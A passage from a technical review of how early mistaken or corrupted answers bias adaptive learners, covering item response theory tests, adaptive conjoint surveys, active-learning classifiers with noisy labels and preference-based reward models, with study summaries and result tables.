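Here b is the item's difficulty, a is its discrimination (how sharply it separates people above and below that difficulty), and c is the chance of guessing right. With c = 0.2, even the weakest examinee has a 20% chance of a right answer. But the chance approaches 100% for a strong examinee, so the model assigns almost zero probability to a strong examinee missing an easy item.

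On an item with difficulty b = 0, discrimination a = 2 and guessing parameter c = 0.2, a person of ability 3 answers wrong 0.2% of the time and a person of ability 0 answers wrong 40% of the time, so one miss favors ability 0 over ability 3 by about 200 to 1. A right answer has a 60% chance at ability 0 and a 20% chance at ability −3, so a lucky guess favors 0 over −3 by only 3 to 1. Under this model, no right answer can favor one ability over another by more than 1/c, which is 5 to 1 here, but a miss has no such limit.

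Two misses on items like this one leave odds of about 40,000 to 1 against ability 3. Even if each later right answer shifted the odds by the maximum factor of 5, it would take seven right answers to restore even odds. In practice it takes more, because the test selects items to match the lowered ability estimate.

Chang and Ying (2008), in *To Weight or Not to Weight*, analyse this second stage mathematically. If an examinee fails a few items at the start, a rule that maximizes information tends to pick easy, highly discriminating items next. Answering them correctly does little to raise the estimate towards the examinee's true ability, unless the test is long enough or can vary in length.

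If the current estimate gives a person a 50% chance of answering an item correctly, a right answer can at most double the odds of any higher ability relative to that estimate, because no chance exceeds 100%. This limit holds however discriminating the item is. At 2 to 1 per answer, overcoming odds of 40,000 to 1 would take 16 right answers. But as the estimate rises, the test gives harder items, and right answers to those are stronger evidence for the higher ability over the original estimate.

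GMAC's *Guess Again* (2011) used data from a live adaptive test to simulate strings of correct answers at different positions. It found that the first items were not the most important, which fits the finding about lucky guesses. It did not simulate strings of wrong answers, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of early mistakes.

### Capping the chance of a right answer

The four-parameter model adds a cap d, so that even the strongest examinee sometimes makes a careless mistake:

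P(right) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With d = 0.98, the person of ability 3 in the earlier example misses the item 2.2% of the time instead of 0.2%. One miss then favors ability 0 by about 19 to 1 instead of 200 to 1. A single miss can favor one ability over another by at most (1 − c)/(1 − d), or 40 to 1.

The cap d allows for misses, and c allows for lucky guesses. The mixture described earlier for preference labels, which has a single error allowance e, is the four-parameter formula with c = e and d = 1 − e.

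In 1981, Barton and Lord proposed capping the probability of a correct answer below 1. According to Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Barton and Lord rescored thousands of students' exams with caps of 0.99 and 0.98 and judged the changes too small to matter in practice. Research on the model then stalled for about 25 years. But an average over all students can hide the effect on the few who start badly. Rulison and Loken found that the cap, together with a weaker prior, lowered the error for able examinees who made two early mistakes, because their estimates climbed faster. This also worked slightly better than starting the test with less discriminating items.

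Gören and colleagues got mixed results with a cap of 0.98. The table gives the root mean square error of the ability estimates. The variable-length tests ended once the model-based standard error of the estimate fell below 0.30.

| Test length and scoring model | No forced errors | First answer wrong | First two answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, three-parameter | 0.358 | 0.419 | 0.435 |
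| 30 items, four-parameter | 0.369 | 0.419 | 0.445 |
| Variable, three-parameter | 0.338 | 0.412 | 0.378 |
| Variable, four-parameter | 0.335 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

The cap did not reduce the error in any of the 30-item tests. In variable-length tests, it clearly reduced the error after one forced mistake but hardly at all after two. Gören and colleagues conclude that the four-parameter model is more robust in variable-length tests and suggest that it may need more items to work well.

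In the table, variable-length tests under the three-parameter model had a larger error after one forced mistake than after two. Early mistakes alone should not produce that order, so something else probably differed between the conditions. Each scoring model also had its own simulated pool of items, so I would not read much into differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between the models.

The variable-length tests were also less precise than the model estimated. They stopped when the model's estimated standard error fell below 0.30, but the actual error was 0.338 with no forced mistakes and 0.412 after one.

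A cap of 0.98 may also be too high. It allows for careless mistakes on 2% of items, while two forced mistakes make up 7% of a 30-item test. Nowak's guarantee for noisy binary search similarly holds only when the allowance exceeds the true error rate. Gören and colleagues cite a later study by Loken and Rulison that estimated caps between 0.72 and 0.89. With a cap of 0.85, a wrong answer could shift the odds by a factor of at most 5.3, close to the limit for a right answer.

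### Does the scoring or the adaptation do the damage?

Green objected in 2011 that the scoring, not the adaptation, causes the bias. Non-adaptive tests that use the same kind of scoring show the same effect. Green added that very able people rarely miss items of medium difficulty, so a study of only those who did is subject to selection bias. The penalty for one mistake in an otherwise perfect test also looks large partly because the scoring scale stretches at its extremes.

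A fixed test in Jian and colleagues shows that scoring alone can lower an ability estimate. Everyone answers the same ten items, which range in difficulty from −4 to 4. Under the three-parameter model with c = 0.2, someone who gets the five easiest right and the rest wrong has an estimated ability of −0.22. If that person also misses the easiest item, the estimate falls to −1.64.

With a cap of 0.95, the same extra mistake lowers the estimate only from −0.13 to −0.19. But the cap does not help if the person misses the third-easiest item instead. The estimate is then −1.82 with the cap and −1.44 without it.

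Green's argument about rare mistakes is sound for honest examinees. If the model is right, people of ability 3 almost never make the mistakes that Rulison and Loken forced on them, so their average score is barely affected. The argument does not apply to planted answers, because whoever plants them decides how often they occur.

The random-query comparison can separate the two explanations. If the same early mistakes increase error as much in a test with randomly chosen items as in an adaptive one, Green would be right about the cause. Gören and colleagues had no group with random items, so the increase in error they found combines the direct effect of the mistakes with any effect on item selection.

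For a rough idea of the control's likely result, suppose a person's true ability is 2, early mistakes have pushed the estimate down to −1, and the test uses the simplest model, with a = 1 and no guessing. The table shows the average evidence, in bits (each bit doubles the odds), that one more honest answer gives for the true ability over the wrong estimate.

| How the next item is chosen | Difficulty of the item | Average evidence for ability 2 over −1 |
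|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, estimate still at −1 | −1 | 0.72 bits |
| Any of three difficulties, equally often | −2, 0 or 2 | 0.93 bits |
| Adaptive, estimate back up to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.37 bits |

Just after the mistakes, the adaptive test provides less information per item than a test that chooses items without using the answers. Once the estimate has climbed halfway back, the adaptive test provides more. In this example, adaptation slows the start of the recovery and speeds up the rest, so its overall effect depends on how many items remain. This agrees with Chang and Ying's finding that a long enough test overcomes the problem.

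Green's objection therefore seems right about the initial drop, which is a direct effect of scoring. It doesn't rule out a selection effect during the recovery, and the evidence here doesn't measure the size of that effect.

Adaptive item selection matters much more if examinees can change their answers afterwards. *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, a short note on test-taking strategies, describes people who deliberately fail the first items to get easier ones. If the test allows it, they can correct those answers at the end. Every recorded answer is then honest, but the early wrong answers determined which items they saw. A perfect record on easy items can't distinguish a fairly able person from a very able one, so the damage comes entirely from item selection.

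### Detecting a bad start and reducing its weight

Candell tested a likelihood ratio for finding examinees who began with random answers. It compares how well the whole record fits a person who answered normally throughout with how well it fits one whose first answers were random. The ratio detected random starts with high accuracy, and other indices did considerably worse.

A test that detects such a start could drop those answers and score the rest. As with the early survey answers that Danaf and colleagues discuss, this is safe if the answers are random but not if they are deliberately wrong, because deliberate wrong answers may depend on what the person knows.

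Chang and Ying recommend giving less weight to the first items of the test. Gao, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, instead weight answers by how well the item's difficulty matches the person's ability. In simulations, this improved estimates both for people who gave aberrant answers and for people who answered normally. They report that it also worked better than traditional methods on real test data. Because better estimates lead to better-matched items, the method can reduce both the direct effect and the selection effect.

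Jian and colleagues describe an older weighting formula, the biweight, that shows the limits of this approach. It gives an answer the weight (1 − (r/4)²)², where r = a(θ − b) is the scaled gap between the estimated ability and the item's difficulty, and it ignores answers with a gap above 4. For a missed item with b = 0 and a = 1, the weight is 0.19 if the estimated ability is 3, and 0.56 if it is 2. But if the early mistakes have pulled the estimate down to 0.5, the weight is 0.97, so the mistakes count almost in full. The weights therefore help most after later answers have already raised the estimate.

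Changing the selection rule seems to matter less, at least when the answers are honest. In *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*, Chen, Ankenmann and Chang compared the standard information rule with four alternatives. The alternatives did marginally better early in the test for people with very low ability, and no rule had an advantage in tests longer than ten items.

### Surveys that cut away preferences

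Preference surveys estimate the hidden value a person places on each feature of a product, and no answer is right or wrong in itself. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) studies surveys in which people repeatedly choose the product they like best.

The original method starts with every possible list of values that sums to 100. After each choice, it discards every list under which another product in the question would be worth more than the chosen one. The remaining lists form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the estimate is always the centre of this region. The next question offers products that are about equally attractive at the centre, and the method tries to cut the region across its longest dimension. This extends the halving search from the ticket example to many dimensions.

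Suppose three features are worth 60, 25 and 15 to someone. The first question is a choice between a product with only feature 1 and one with only feature 2. If the person clicks on the second product by mistake, the method discards every list of values in which feature 1 is worth more than feature 2, including the true one. The closest remaining list is 42.5, 42.5 and 15, and no number of correct answers can bring the estimate closer than that.

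As in the ticket example, no later answer can reveal the mistake, because the method chooses each question so that every possible answer leaves some lists still possible. Toubia and colleagues suggest that this kind of error propagation explains why the original method beat non-adaptive designs when answer errors were rare but not when they were common.

#### Adding an error allowance

The repaired method assumes that a person picks their preferred product with probability q and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two products and q = 0.9, the first answer multiplies the probabilities by the same factors as in the ticket example with an error allowance of 0.1.

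After several questions, the model is a mixture of many regions. Each region is the set of lists consistent with some subset of the answers, and regions that fit more answers get more weight. If later answers contradict an early mistake, no list fits every answer, so the regions defined without the mistaken answer come to hold most of the weight.

The number of subsets doubles with every question, from 1,024 after ten questions to 65,536 after 16. The software therefore starts with the regions of greatest weight and stops after a time limit, which was one second per question in the field. A 60-question loop would have about 10¹⁸ subsets, so it would rely on this shortcut far more.

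The repaired method doesn't need an exact value for q. In a sensitivity test, its error stayed about the same over a wide range of assumed values and rose only near the values that represent random choice or certainty.

#### Simulated respondents

Toubia and colleagues simulated eight-question surveys about products with four features, in which some respondents answered accurately and others noisily. If two products differ only in one feature, and one has its best level while the other has its worst, the average noisy respondent prefers the better product 88% of the time and the average accurate respondent 99.8%. Errors could occur at any question, not only at the start.

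The table gives the error of the estimates as a fraction of the average size of the true values, so 0.6 means 60%. All the estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, a method that fits everyone's answers together, so each person's estimate also uses other people's answers.

| Respondents | Random questions | Original cutting method | With error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, tastes vary widely | 0.669 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
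| Noisy, tastes similar | 0.645 | 0.630 | 0.612 |
| Accurate, tastes vary widely | 0.583 | 0.497 | 0.487 |
| Accurate, tastes similar | 0.489 | 0.441 | 0.438 |

The original method's questions were better than random ones in every group. Its advantage was smallest for noisy respondents with similar tastes, at 2%, and the error allowance raised it to 5%. In the other three groups, the allowance made much less difference than switching from random to adaptive questions.

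In all four groups in the same simulations, the allowance helped more when used only for the estimate than when used only to choose questions. For noisy respondents with varied tastes, the original method, with the centre of its final region as the estimate, had an error of 0.778. Using the allowance only to choose questions lowered the error to 0.759, using it only for the estimate lowered it to 0.648, and using it for both lowered it to 0.645.

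Most of the harm in these surveys therefore came from how the answers were interpreted, and refitting the same answers repaired much of it. However, an allowance for mistakes pulls estimates towards the middle, which can reduce the error of a short survey even if nobody makes a mistake. Eight questions also leave little time for a selection effect to build up, and an experiment with all the mistakes at the start could give a different result.

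#### The wine survey

Toubia and colleagues then tested the methods on 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The sponsors wanted to know whether people would accept screw caps on good wine. Each person answered two sets of ten questions, each set designed by a different method. Afterwards everyone ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one of their preferred cases. The researchers measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

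The original cutting method reached an average correlation of 0.468 in Australia and New Zealand, against 0.430 for a fixed set of questions. In a separate group there, the version with an error allowance reached 0.483, against 0.449 for a design based on the average tastes in an earlier survey. The corresponding figures in the United States were 0.300 and 0.293. Across all panels, both advantages narrowly missed significance at the 5% level.

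The only direct comparison of the two versions of the cutting method came from a programming error that assigned 204 Australian respondents to both. The version with the allowance predicted better, but the sample was too small for the difference to be significant. The field evidence for the repair is therefore weak, and it contains no information about early mistakes in particular, because nobody knows which answers were wrong.

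The estimation method mattered more. Averaged over all the ways of choosing questions, hierarchical Bayes reached a correlation of 0.411, compared with 0.350 for the centre of the final region without the error allowance and 0.366 with it.

### From one person to a model of many people

These studies suggest how wrong early answers affect a preference learner, but several differences limit how far their numbers apply. One is the asymmetry between misses and lucky guesses in adaptive tests. A plain Bradley–Terry model has neither a guessing floor nor a cap, so a surprising answer in either direction can count as almost unlimited evidence. A flipped label that favors a bad option can therefore do as much harm as one that counts against a good option. Adding a single error allowance to the model limits the effect of both equally.

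An ability test also measures one number, so every later answer provides evidence about it, and the estimate can recover from an early mistake even if the test never repeats an item. A preference survey measures more than one. The wine survey had five features with four levels each, or 15 independent values, and asked ten questions per method. A neural reward model has far more parameters, and honest answers about one kind of comparison may provide little information about another. Adaptive tests therefore probably recover faster than a reward model would with the same number of questions.

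Pooling labels from many annotators reduces the effect of early mistakes, if the mistakes are independent and the other annotators judge similar comparisons. Two mistakes are 7% of a 30-item test but 0.2% of 1,000 labels. The success of hierarchical Bayes in the wine survey shows how much people's answers can help estimate one another's tastes. Pooling protects least in the first rounds, when there are few labels, and it fails if a whole group of annotators misreads the same instruction.

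Most adaptive tests also treat item difficulties as known, although developers estimated them beforehand from other people's answers. A preference learner has no such separate stage, so corrupted labels in a shared reward model are more like errors in those estimates than like one examinee's bad start. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, explain that random errors of this kind make an adaptive test's reported standard errors too small. Large errors also make the ability estimates less accurate, especially for very high and very low abilities.

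Some shared errors do little harm, however. DeMars (2022), in *The (non)impact of misfitting items in computerized adaptive testing*, found that ability estimates changed little in practice even when 30% of the items did not fit the scoring model. The study did not examine planted answers.

A mistake can also spread further in a preference loop than in the wine surveys. Each wine consumer had a separate survey, so one person's mistaken choice never changed the questions an adaptive method selected for someone else. In a loop with a shared reward model, the first annotators' answers help determine which comparisons all later annotators see.

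## Classifiers that choose their own labels: experiments with wrong labels

Image and text classifiers usually have far more parameters than the models behind adaptive tests, so experiments on them are closer to learning a neural reward model. Each label names an example's category instead of the better of two options. The loop is otherwise the same, and a near-tie rule picks the examples whose predicted category is least certain. Nearly all of the studies also run a learner that queries random examples for comparison.

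### A first set that covers only part of the target

Developers who want to detect a rare kind of document, such as hate speech about a religion, often find their first examples by keyword search, which captures only some varieties. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, simulated this skew using only correct labels. Each run began with 100 documents. Half belonged to the target class, and all of those came from one subgroup of it. The learner then chose 100 more documents in each of ten rounds.

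In a collection of social media comments, hate speech against religious groups made up 1.3% of the training data, and the first set contained only hate speech against Muslims. The learner had to find the comments about seven other groups on its own. In a collection of news articles, the target was world and sports news, but the first set had no sports. The table gives the share of target documents in the test data that the final classifier found, averaged over 25 runs.

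| Query rule | Sports news (missing from first set) | Hate speech, missing groups | Hate speech, group in first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Near-tie | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| Information gain | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Farthest from any labelled document | 90% | 16% | 30% |
| Discriminator | 91% | 55% | 53% |
| Discriminator, half of each batch from predicted hate speech or target news | 91% | 37% | 34% |

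Three further rules found 10–14% of the missing hate speech. The discriminator is a second classifier that learns to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, and the learner requests labels for the documents that look least like those already labelled. This rule doesn't use the predicted categories, so errors in what the learner classifies as hate speech can't directly affect which documents it picks. Ignoring the predictions isn't enough, because the rule that picks the farthest documents also ignores them and did no better than random choice. Silcock and Löwe have no explanation for the difference.

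On news, the skewed start hardly mattered, probably because sports articles are easy to recognise once a few have labels. The discriminator did worse there than the near-tie rule. It picked 83 target articles, compared with 219 for the near-tie rule, and its classifier produced more false positives.

Silcock and Löwe attribute the near-tie rule's failure on hate speech to false certainty about the missing groups, as in the four-group example. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of the 69 hateful comments that the near-tie learner labelled, about 27 (39%) concerned the missing groups, whereas 1,000 random picks would contain about 8. The learner still found only 2% of such comments in the test data, so the extra examples helped little. It also found only about 5% of all hate speech whether or not the first set was skewed, so the skewed start does not explain this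 weakness.

#### Evidence that the start matters little

By contrast, Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019) found no class bias in older experiments on text, because the final labelled sets were almost evenly divided among the categories, as the full data were. Their paper, *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, reports 2,304 experiments with correct labels on eight data sets of 120,000 to 3.6 million documents. The learner used FastText, a small neural network, and picked the documents whose predicted categories had the highest entropy.

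The random first set hardly affected which documents the learner chose. Two runs from different first sets shared 43–80% of their documents, compared with 44–81% for two runs from the same first set and under 4% for random picks. But with naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, runs from different first sets shared only 14–16% of their documents on three of the eight data sets, while runs from the same first set always chose identical documents.

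These results are compatible with the hate-speech experiment, because Prabhu and colleagues started from random sets, used equally common categories, and had at least 23,000 documents labelled per run, compared with 1,100 in the hate-speech experiment. A learner can also sample categories evenly and still miss one kind of document within a category.

### Active against random selection when labels are wrong

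Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, studied image classifiers whose annotator made mistakes from the first labelled set onward, at a rate of 30% in the main experiments. Their near-tie learner beat random selection when the labels were clean but did worse when they were noisy. They argue that the examples an active learner picks strongly influence the boundary between categories, so mislabelling one of them does more harm than mislabelling a random example.

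Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, tested this argument on smaller models. Wrong labels could hurt a near-tie learner more than a random one either because it collects more of them, since people make more mistakes on hard examples, or because each one does more harm near the boundary. Uy used logistic regression on three data sets (breast tumours, banknotes and telescope readings), with 100 runs for each condition, budgets of up to 120 labels and error rates from 0 to 30%. Errors were either random or more likely on hard examples.

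With clean labels, the near-tie rule raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two categories, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points over the whole run. Its average advantage stayed positive on all three data sets at every error rate. On the tumour data, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%, errors concentrated on hard examples cut the advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than random errors did. There was no reliable difference between the two kinds of error on the other two data sets.

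Uy then gave another near-tie learner random errors, at a rate that matched the average share of wrong labels the first learner had collected. If errors near the boundary were more harmful than random ones, the first learner should have done worse. It did not do reliably worse on any data set, and on the telescope data it did better at two error rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points. For simple models, this counts against Forhad and Shi's argument. The question remains open for neural networks, which can memorise individual wrong labels.

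The results also depend on the measure of success. On clean telescope data, the near-tie rule improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points at 120 labels. But it lowered the share of gamma rays detected by 9.2 points when false alarms were capped at 10% of background events. An experiment that tracks only one measure could therefore miss lasting damage to another.

#### A 2020 study of Bayesian active learning

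Atighehchian, Branchaud-Charron and Lacoste (2020), in *Bayesian active learning for production, a systematic study and a reusable library*, shuffled 5% or 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. About one in ten shuffled labels is still right, so the true error rates were slightly lower. The learner started with 500 random images and added 100 at a time. The table gives its loss on test images, averaged over five runs (lower is better).

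| Labels collected | Shuffled | Random | Information gain | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 20,000 | none | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Atighehchian and colleagues conclude that label noise reduces active learning's gain over random selection but does not remove it. Their results support this for the information-gain rule at 10,000 labels, where the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.02. At 5,000 labels the gain disappears, although the difference is within the variation between runs. At 20,000 labels, both active rules gain more over random selection with shuffled labels than without. The information-gain rule therefore compared worst with random selection early on and had overtaken it by the end, even though wrong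 labels kept arriving.

Entropy beat information gain under noise, which is surprising because information gain is meant to exclude unpredictability caused by unreliable labels. But it can do so only if the model allows for labeling errors.

*Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) reports an experiment with wrong labels on images of handwritten digits. The researchers raised the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 images in the pool by one, so that a 0 was labelled as a 1. The variance and information-gain rules lost more accuracy than the paper's own method. The researchers believe that these rules tend to select mislabelled images because such images change the model so much.

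### How a wrong label moves the next queries

A wrong label can cause a learner to choose later queries near it. In *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps*, Marple, Gorsich and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to predict how fast a vehicle can cross different kinds of terrain. Each label came from a physics simulation that could take over a week, and a few simulations gave wrong results. The learner trained 20 networks on random resamples of the labels and requested new labels for terrain on which no more than half of the networks agreed.

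In a test with a known answer, this learner reached a median accuracy of 98.9% after 212 correct labels, against 95.4% for random selection. When 10% of the labels were wrong, it still did better than random selection, but by a smaller margin. To explain why it still did better, Marple and colleagues suggest that a wrong label creates a small region of disagreement around itself, so the learner asks about nearby points, whose labels count against the wrong one, but they did not count such queries.

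Resampling helps create that disagreement. If each resample is as large as the full set of labels, about 37% of the networks are trained without a given wrong label. The learner also used an eighth of its queries on points outside the region of disagreement, in case the networks' predictions there were confident but wrong. Querying these points slowed learning only slightly in the tests.

This is the self-correction expected under false doubt. It depends on the networks disagreeing near the wrong label and on the pool containing similar examples that the learner can still ask about. Several consistent wrong labels in one area could make all the networks agree on the wrong answer.

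Wrong labels spread over the whole data set have a broader effect. In *Noisy Batch Active Learning with Deterministic Annealing*, Gupta, Sahu and Lin (2019) flipped 10–40% of the labels that image classifiers queried and measured how often repeated predictions by the same model disagreed. With 30% errors on street-number photographs, this uncertainty score fell from 0.42 to 0.21 over the first five rounds. With an added layer that estimates how often one category is mistaken for another, it fell to 0.07. The layer is an error allowance learned from the data separately for each pair of categories.

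The score mattered because their query rule chose almost at random while the model was uncertain and more selectively as the model became certain. At a 40% error rate on handwritten digits, uncertainty stayed high, so the rule kept choosing almost at random and performed worse than the entropy and information-gain rules. Adding the layer fixed this. Random selection also did best in the early rounds of all their experiments, including those with clean labels.

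#### Rules that treat a region as covered

A wrong label can also stop a learner from returning to an area. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) studies selection rules for very small labelling budgets. These rules choose typical examples that together represent the whole pool. One of them, ProbCover, picks the image with the most uncovered neighbours within a fixed radius and then counts them all as covered. If the image's label is wrong, the rule still counts the area as covered, even though it has no correctly labelled representative.

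ProbCover doesn't use labels to choose images, so wrong labels don't bias its choices, but it also can't correct for them. Shafir and colleagues add a filter that flags labels that look inconsistent with the others. Their version ignores flagged labels when determining which areas are covered, so it returns to those areas and requests a label for a different image. On photographs in 100 categories, it outperformed ProbCover, including in tests with a perfect filter and 20%, 50% or 80% random errors. It also helped with real human labels, 40% of which were wrong.

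Their method makes the queries depend on the labels again, this time to correct errors. This can backfire when people make mistakes on a whole cluster of hard images, because the learner keeps returning to an area where new labels are also likely to be wrong. For such cases, Shafir and colleagues reduce the value of returning in proportion to the estimated error rate. If the estimate is 40%, a neighbour of a flagged image counts 0.6 times as much as an uncovered one.

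### Spending part of the budget on checking old labels

A learner can also recheck an old example, but each check uses a label that could have gone to a new one. In *Deep Active Learning with Noisy Oracle in Object Detection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off for models that draw a box around each object in an image and name its category. Annotators missed or misnamed 20% of the objects, while checks were wrong 5% of the time. Each check used as much of the labeling budget as one new label.

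Checking random labels was worse than not checking at all. Forty random checks find about eight errors, whereas the same budget could provide 40 new labels, about 32 of them correct. Schubert and colleagues got better results by checking the labels that conflicted most with the model's predictions. Over 90% of the objects flagged as missing were missing, and over half of the flagged category names were wrong, with that share rising as the model improved.

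A learner that chose images at random and spent a fifth of its budget on targeted checks scored 80.9% on the standard accuracy measure after 4,000 labels and checks, compared with 77.4% without checks. Adding an entropy rule for choosing images raised the score to 82.9%. The checks stopped helping when they took up about 30% of the budget, a limit that probably depends on the error rate. The model was worst at flagging wrong category names in the early rounds.

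Forhad and Shi have the same annotator recheck labels, and the annotator is wrong 30% of the time on repeat labels too. If the new label replaces the old one, 30% of the checked labels are wrong afterwards, so checking reduces errors only if more than 30% of the selected labels were wrong to begin with. Their method selects labels of examples that are close to the decision boundary, or labels that disagree with those of similar examples. With a fifth of the budget used for checks, it reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when the learner checked random labels. On photographs, it reached 47%, compared with 43%.

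Such simulations assume that a person who made a mistake once may get it right the next time. Gupta, Sahu and Lin had five people classify each recording in a set of sounds and took the majority answer. For 17.5% of the frog recordings, the majority answer was still not "frog". Shafir and colleagues expect annotators to repeat their mistakes, so their method asks about a similar example instead of the same one.

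### When the errors arrive

None of these experiments compares early errors with the same number of late ones. Most apply a constant error rate throughout the run, so the learner never gets a period of only correct labels in which it could recover. Uy keeps the first 20 labels correct, which excludes errors from the rounds where they would be most likely to do damage. Silcock and Löwe change only the start of the run, and they skew the initial data without adding wrong labels.

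The active learner falls below random selection in Forhad and Shi, where errors begin with the first set, but stays ahead in Uy, where the first labels are clean. The two studies also differ in their data, models and budgets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing, although the results are what one would expect if early errors mattered most.

Random errors also rarely produce a consistent run of wrong labels at the start, which does the most damage in the hand-worked models. The chance that the first three labels are all wrong is 2.7% at an error rate of 30% and 0.1% at an error rate of 10%. An average over 20 or 100 runs therefore includes few or no such starts, and a learner could look robust in these experiments but still fail against someone who deliberately gives wrong answers to the first few queries.

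## Preference and reward models: experiments with wrong comparisons

Most of the classifier experiments spread their wrong labels over the whole run. A simulation of people who change their minds more closely resembles a corrupted start, because all the misleading answers come first and every later answer is honest.

### People who change their minds

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Each patient has several features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, and the simulated person picks the patient with the higher weighted sum. Three learners each ask up to 50 questions, chosen at random, by a near-tie rule or by expected information gain. All three fit the same kind of linear classifier to all the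 answers, so they differ only in how they choose questions. Keswani and colleagues measured how many of 1,000 new comparisons each learner predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

In the main test, a person's weights change after about 10, 20 or 30 answers. Accuracy is then measured against the new weights, so the early answers act as misleading labels and the later ones as honest labels. If the new weights are unrelated to the old ones, about half of the early answers are wrong. If the person keeps only the most important feature, a rough calculation for random comparisons gives 27% wrong early answers with five features and 33% with ten. This is a milder test than a run of deliberately wrong labels, because an attacker could make every early label wrong. But a single set of weights produced all the early answers, so no answers conflict until the change.

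Before the change, both active learners were more accurate than the random one. After it, the results depended on the number of features and the size and timing of the change.

- With five features and a change after 10 answers to the single most important feature, the information-gain learner overtook the random learner within 10 questions on average. The near-tie learner took longer. After later changes, both recovered more slowly and incompletely.
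- With ten features and the same kind of change after 20 or 30 answers, both active learners stayed level with the random learner or below it for the rest of the run.
- When the person switched to unrelated weights, recovery was worst. With five features, the information-gain learner still overtook the random one within 20 questions on average. With ten features, neither active learner did.

In the ten-feature runs, the active learners lost their lead, so the change reduced their accuracy more than it reduced the random learner's. A selection effect would produce this pattern, but the direct effect may also differ between the learners. The active learners had chosen questions that estimated the old weights precisely, so their early answers may influence the final fit more than answers to random questions would. Replaying the questions from a run in which the person held the new weights from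 the start would separate the two effects. Keswani and colleagues had no such run, so their results show when an active learner overtakes a random one, not when it recovers to the accuracy of a clean run.

Timing also matters because the classifier weights all answers equally. Old answers make up 20% of the final 50 labels if the change comes at question 10, and 60% if it comes at question 30. Good questions can't compensate for the larger share.

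Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who answer inconsistently throughout. In one version, a random error shifts the difference in value between the two patients, so mistakes fall mostly on close calls. The information-gain learner outperformed random questioning even when these errors were large. The near-tie learner did so only when they were small, probably because it keeps asking the questions that people answer least reliably. In another version, the weights vary from one question to the next, and the active learners did about as well as the random one at almost every noise level.

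Real people seem to be unstable in both ways. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which participants judged 60 kidney allocations a day over ten days. For some comparisons repeated daily, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's own usual answer. Many participants' weights also changed between sessions.

### When the model of choice is wrong

A misspecified model can mislead an adaptive learner even when every answer is honest. Sloman and colleagues tested this by simulating choices about gambles, such as choosing between an even chance of winning or losing $10 and no change. They used 200 random gambles, and the learner asked 100 questions in each of 1,000 runs. The learner's model was expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

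When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, the information-gain learner and the random learner both reached the best possible fit, but the information-gain learner did so faster. Sloman and colleagues then generated choices from cumulative prospect theory, which also allows for distorted probabilities and for losses that hurt more than equal gains please. They set its parameters so that no version of expected utility theory could reproduce those choices. The information-gain learner had consistently higher prediction error than the random learner, and the gap was generally larger the further the learner's model was from the truth.

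In Sloman and colleagues' simulation, every new answer conflicts with the model's assumptions in the same way, so asking more questions doesn't remove the problem. A learner should recover more easily from early corrupted labels, because they become a smaller share of the data as correct ones arrive.

Assuming that people choose more erratically than they really do reduced the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge picks the worse option 0.25% of the time when the reward gap is 6. If the model halves every gap, that probability rises to 4.7%, so a wrong answer is less surprising. At a gap of 12, however, the halved model's probability of a wrong answer is again 0.25%. An error allowance also makes wrong answers less surprising, but it sets a minimum probability at every gap, so it protects better against a flipped label on an easy comparison.

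#### Does the allowance work through the fit or the questions?

In one of Sloman and colleagues' linear regression simulations, the learner fitted a straight line to data from a curve, and adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones. When the model could represent the curve, adaptive questions reduced the error faster than random ones. In linear models with known noise, answers don't affect which questions come next, so the harm came from which points the learner asked about, not from wrong answers influencing later questions.

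Raising the assumed noise tenfold removed the disadvantage of adaptive questions. This could have happened because the learner chose different questions or because it interpreted the answers more cautiously. To find out, Sloman and colleagues kept the questions chosen under the low noise setting and used the high setting only to fit the model to the answers. The improvement was nearly as large, so almost all of it came from interpreting the answers more cautiously.

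Toubia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their product surveys, where allowing for errors helped more when estimating preferences than when choosing questions. Both results suggest that developers who discover a problem late can repair some of the damage by refitting the model to the labels they already have. However, neither simulation concentrated wrong answers at the start.

### Robots trained by an unreliable teacher

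In reinforcement learning from comparisons, early errors can also bias later queries through the policy being trained, which produces the behaviour that people compare. Researchers usually test this feedback loop on simulated robots with a simulated teacher, a program that answers comparisons using the true reward.

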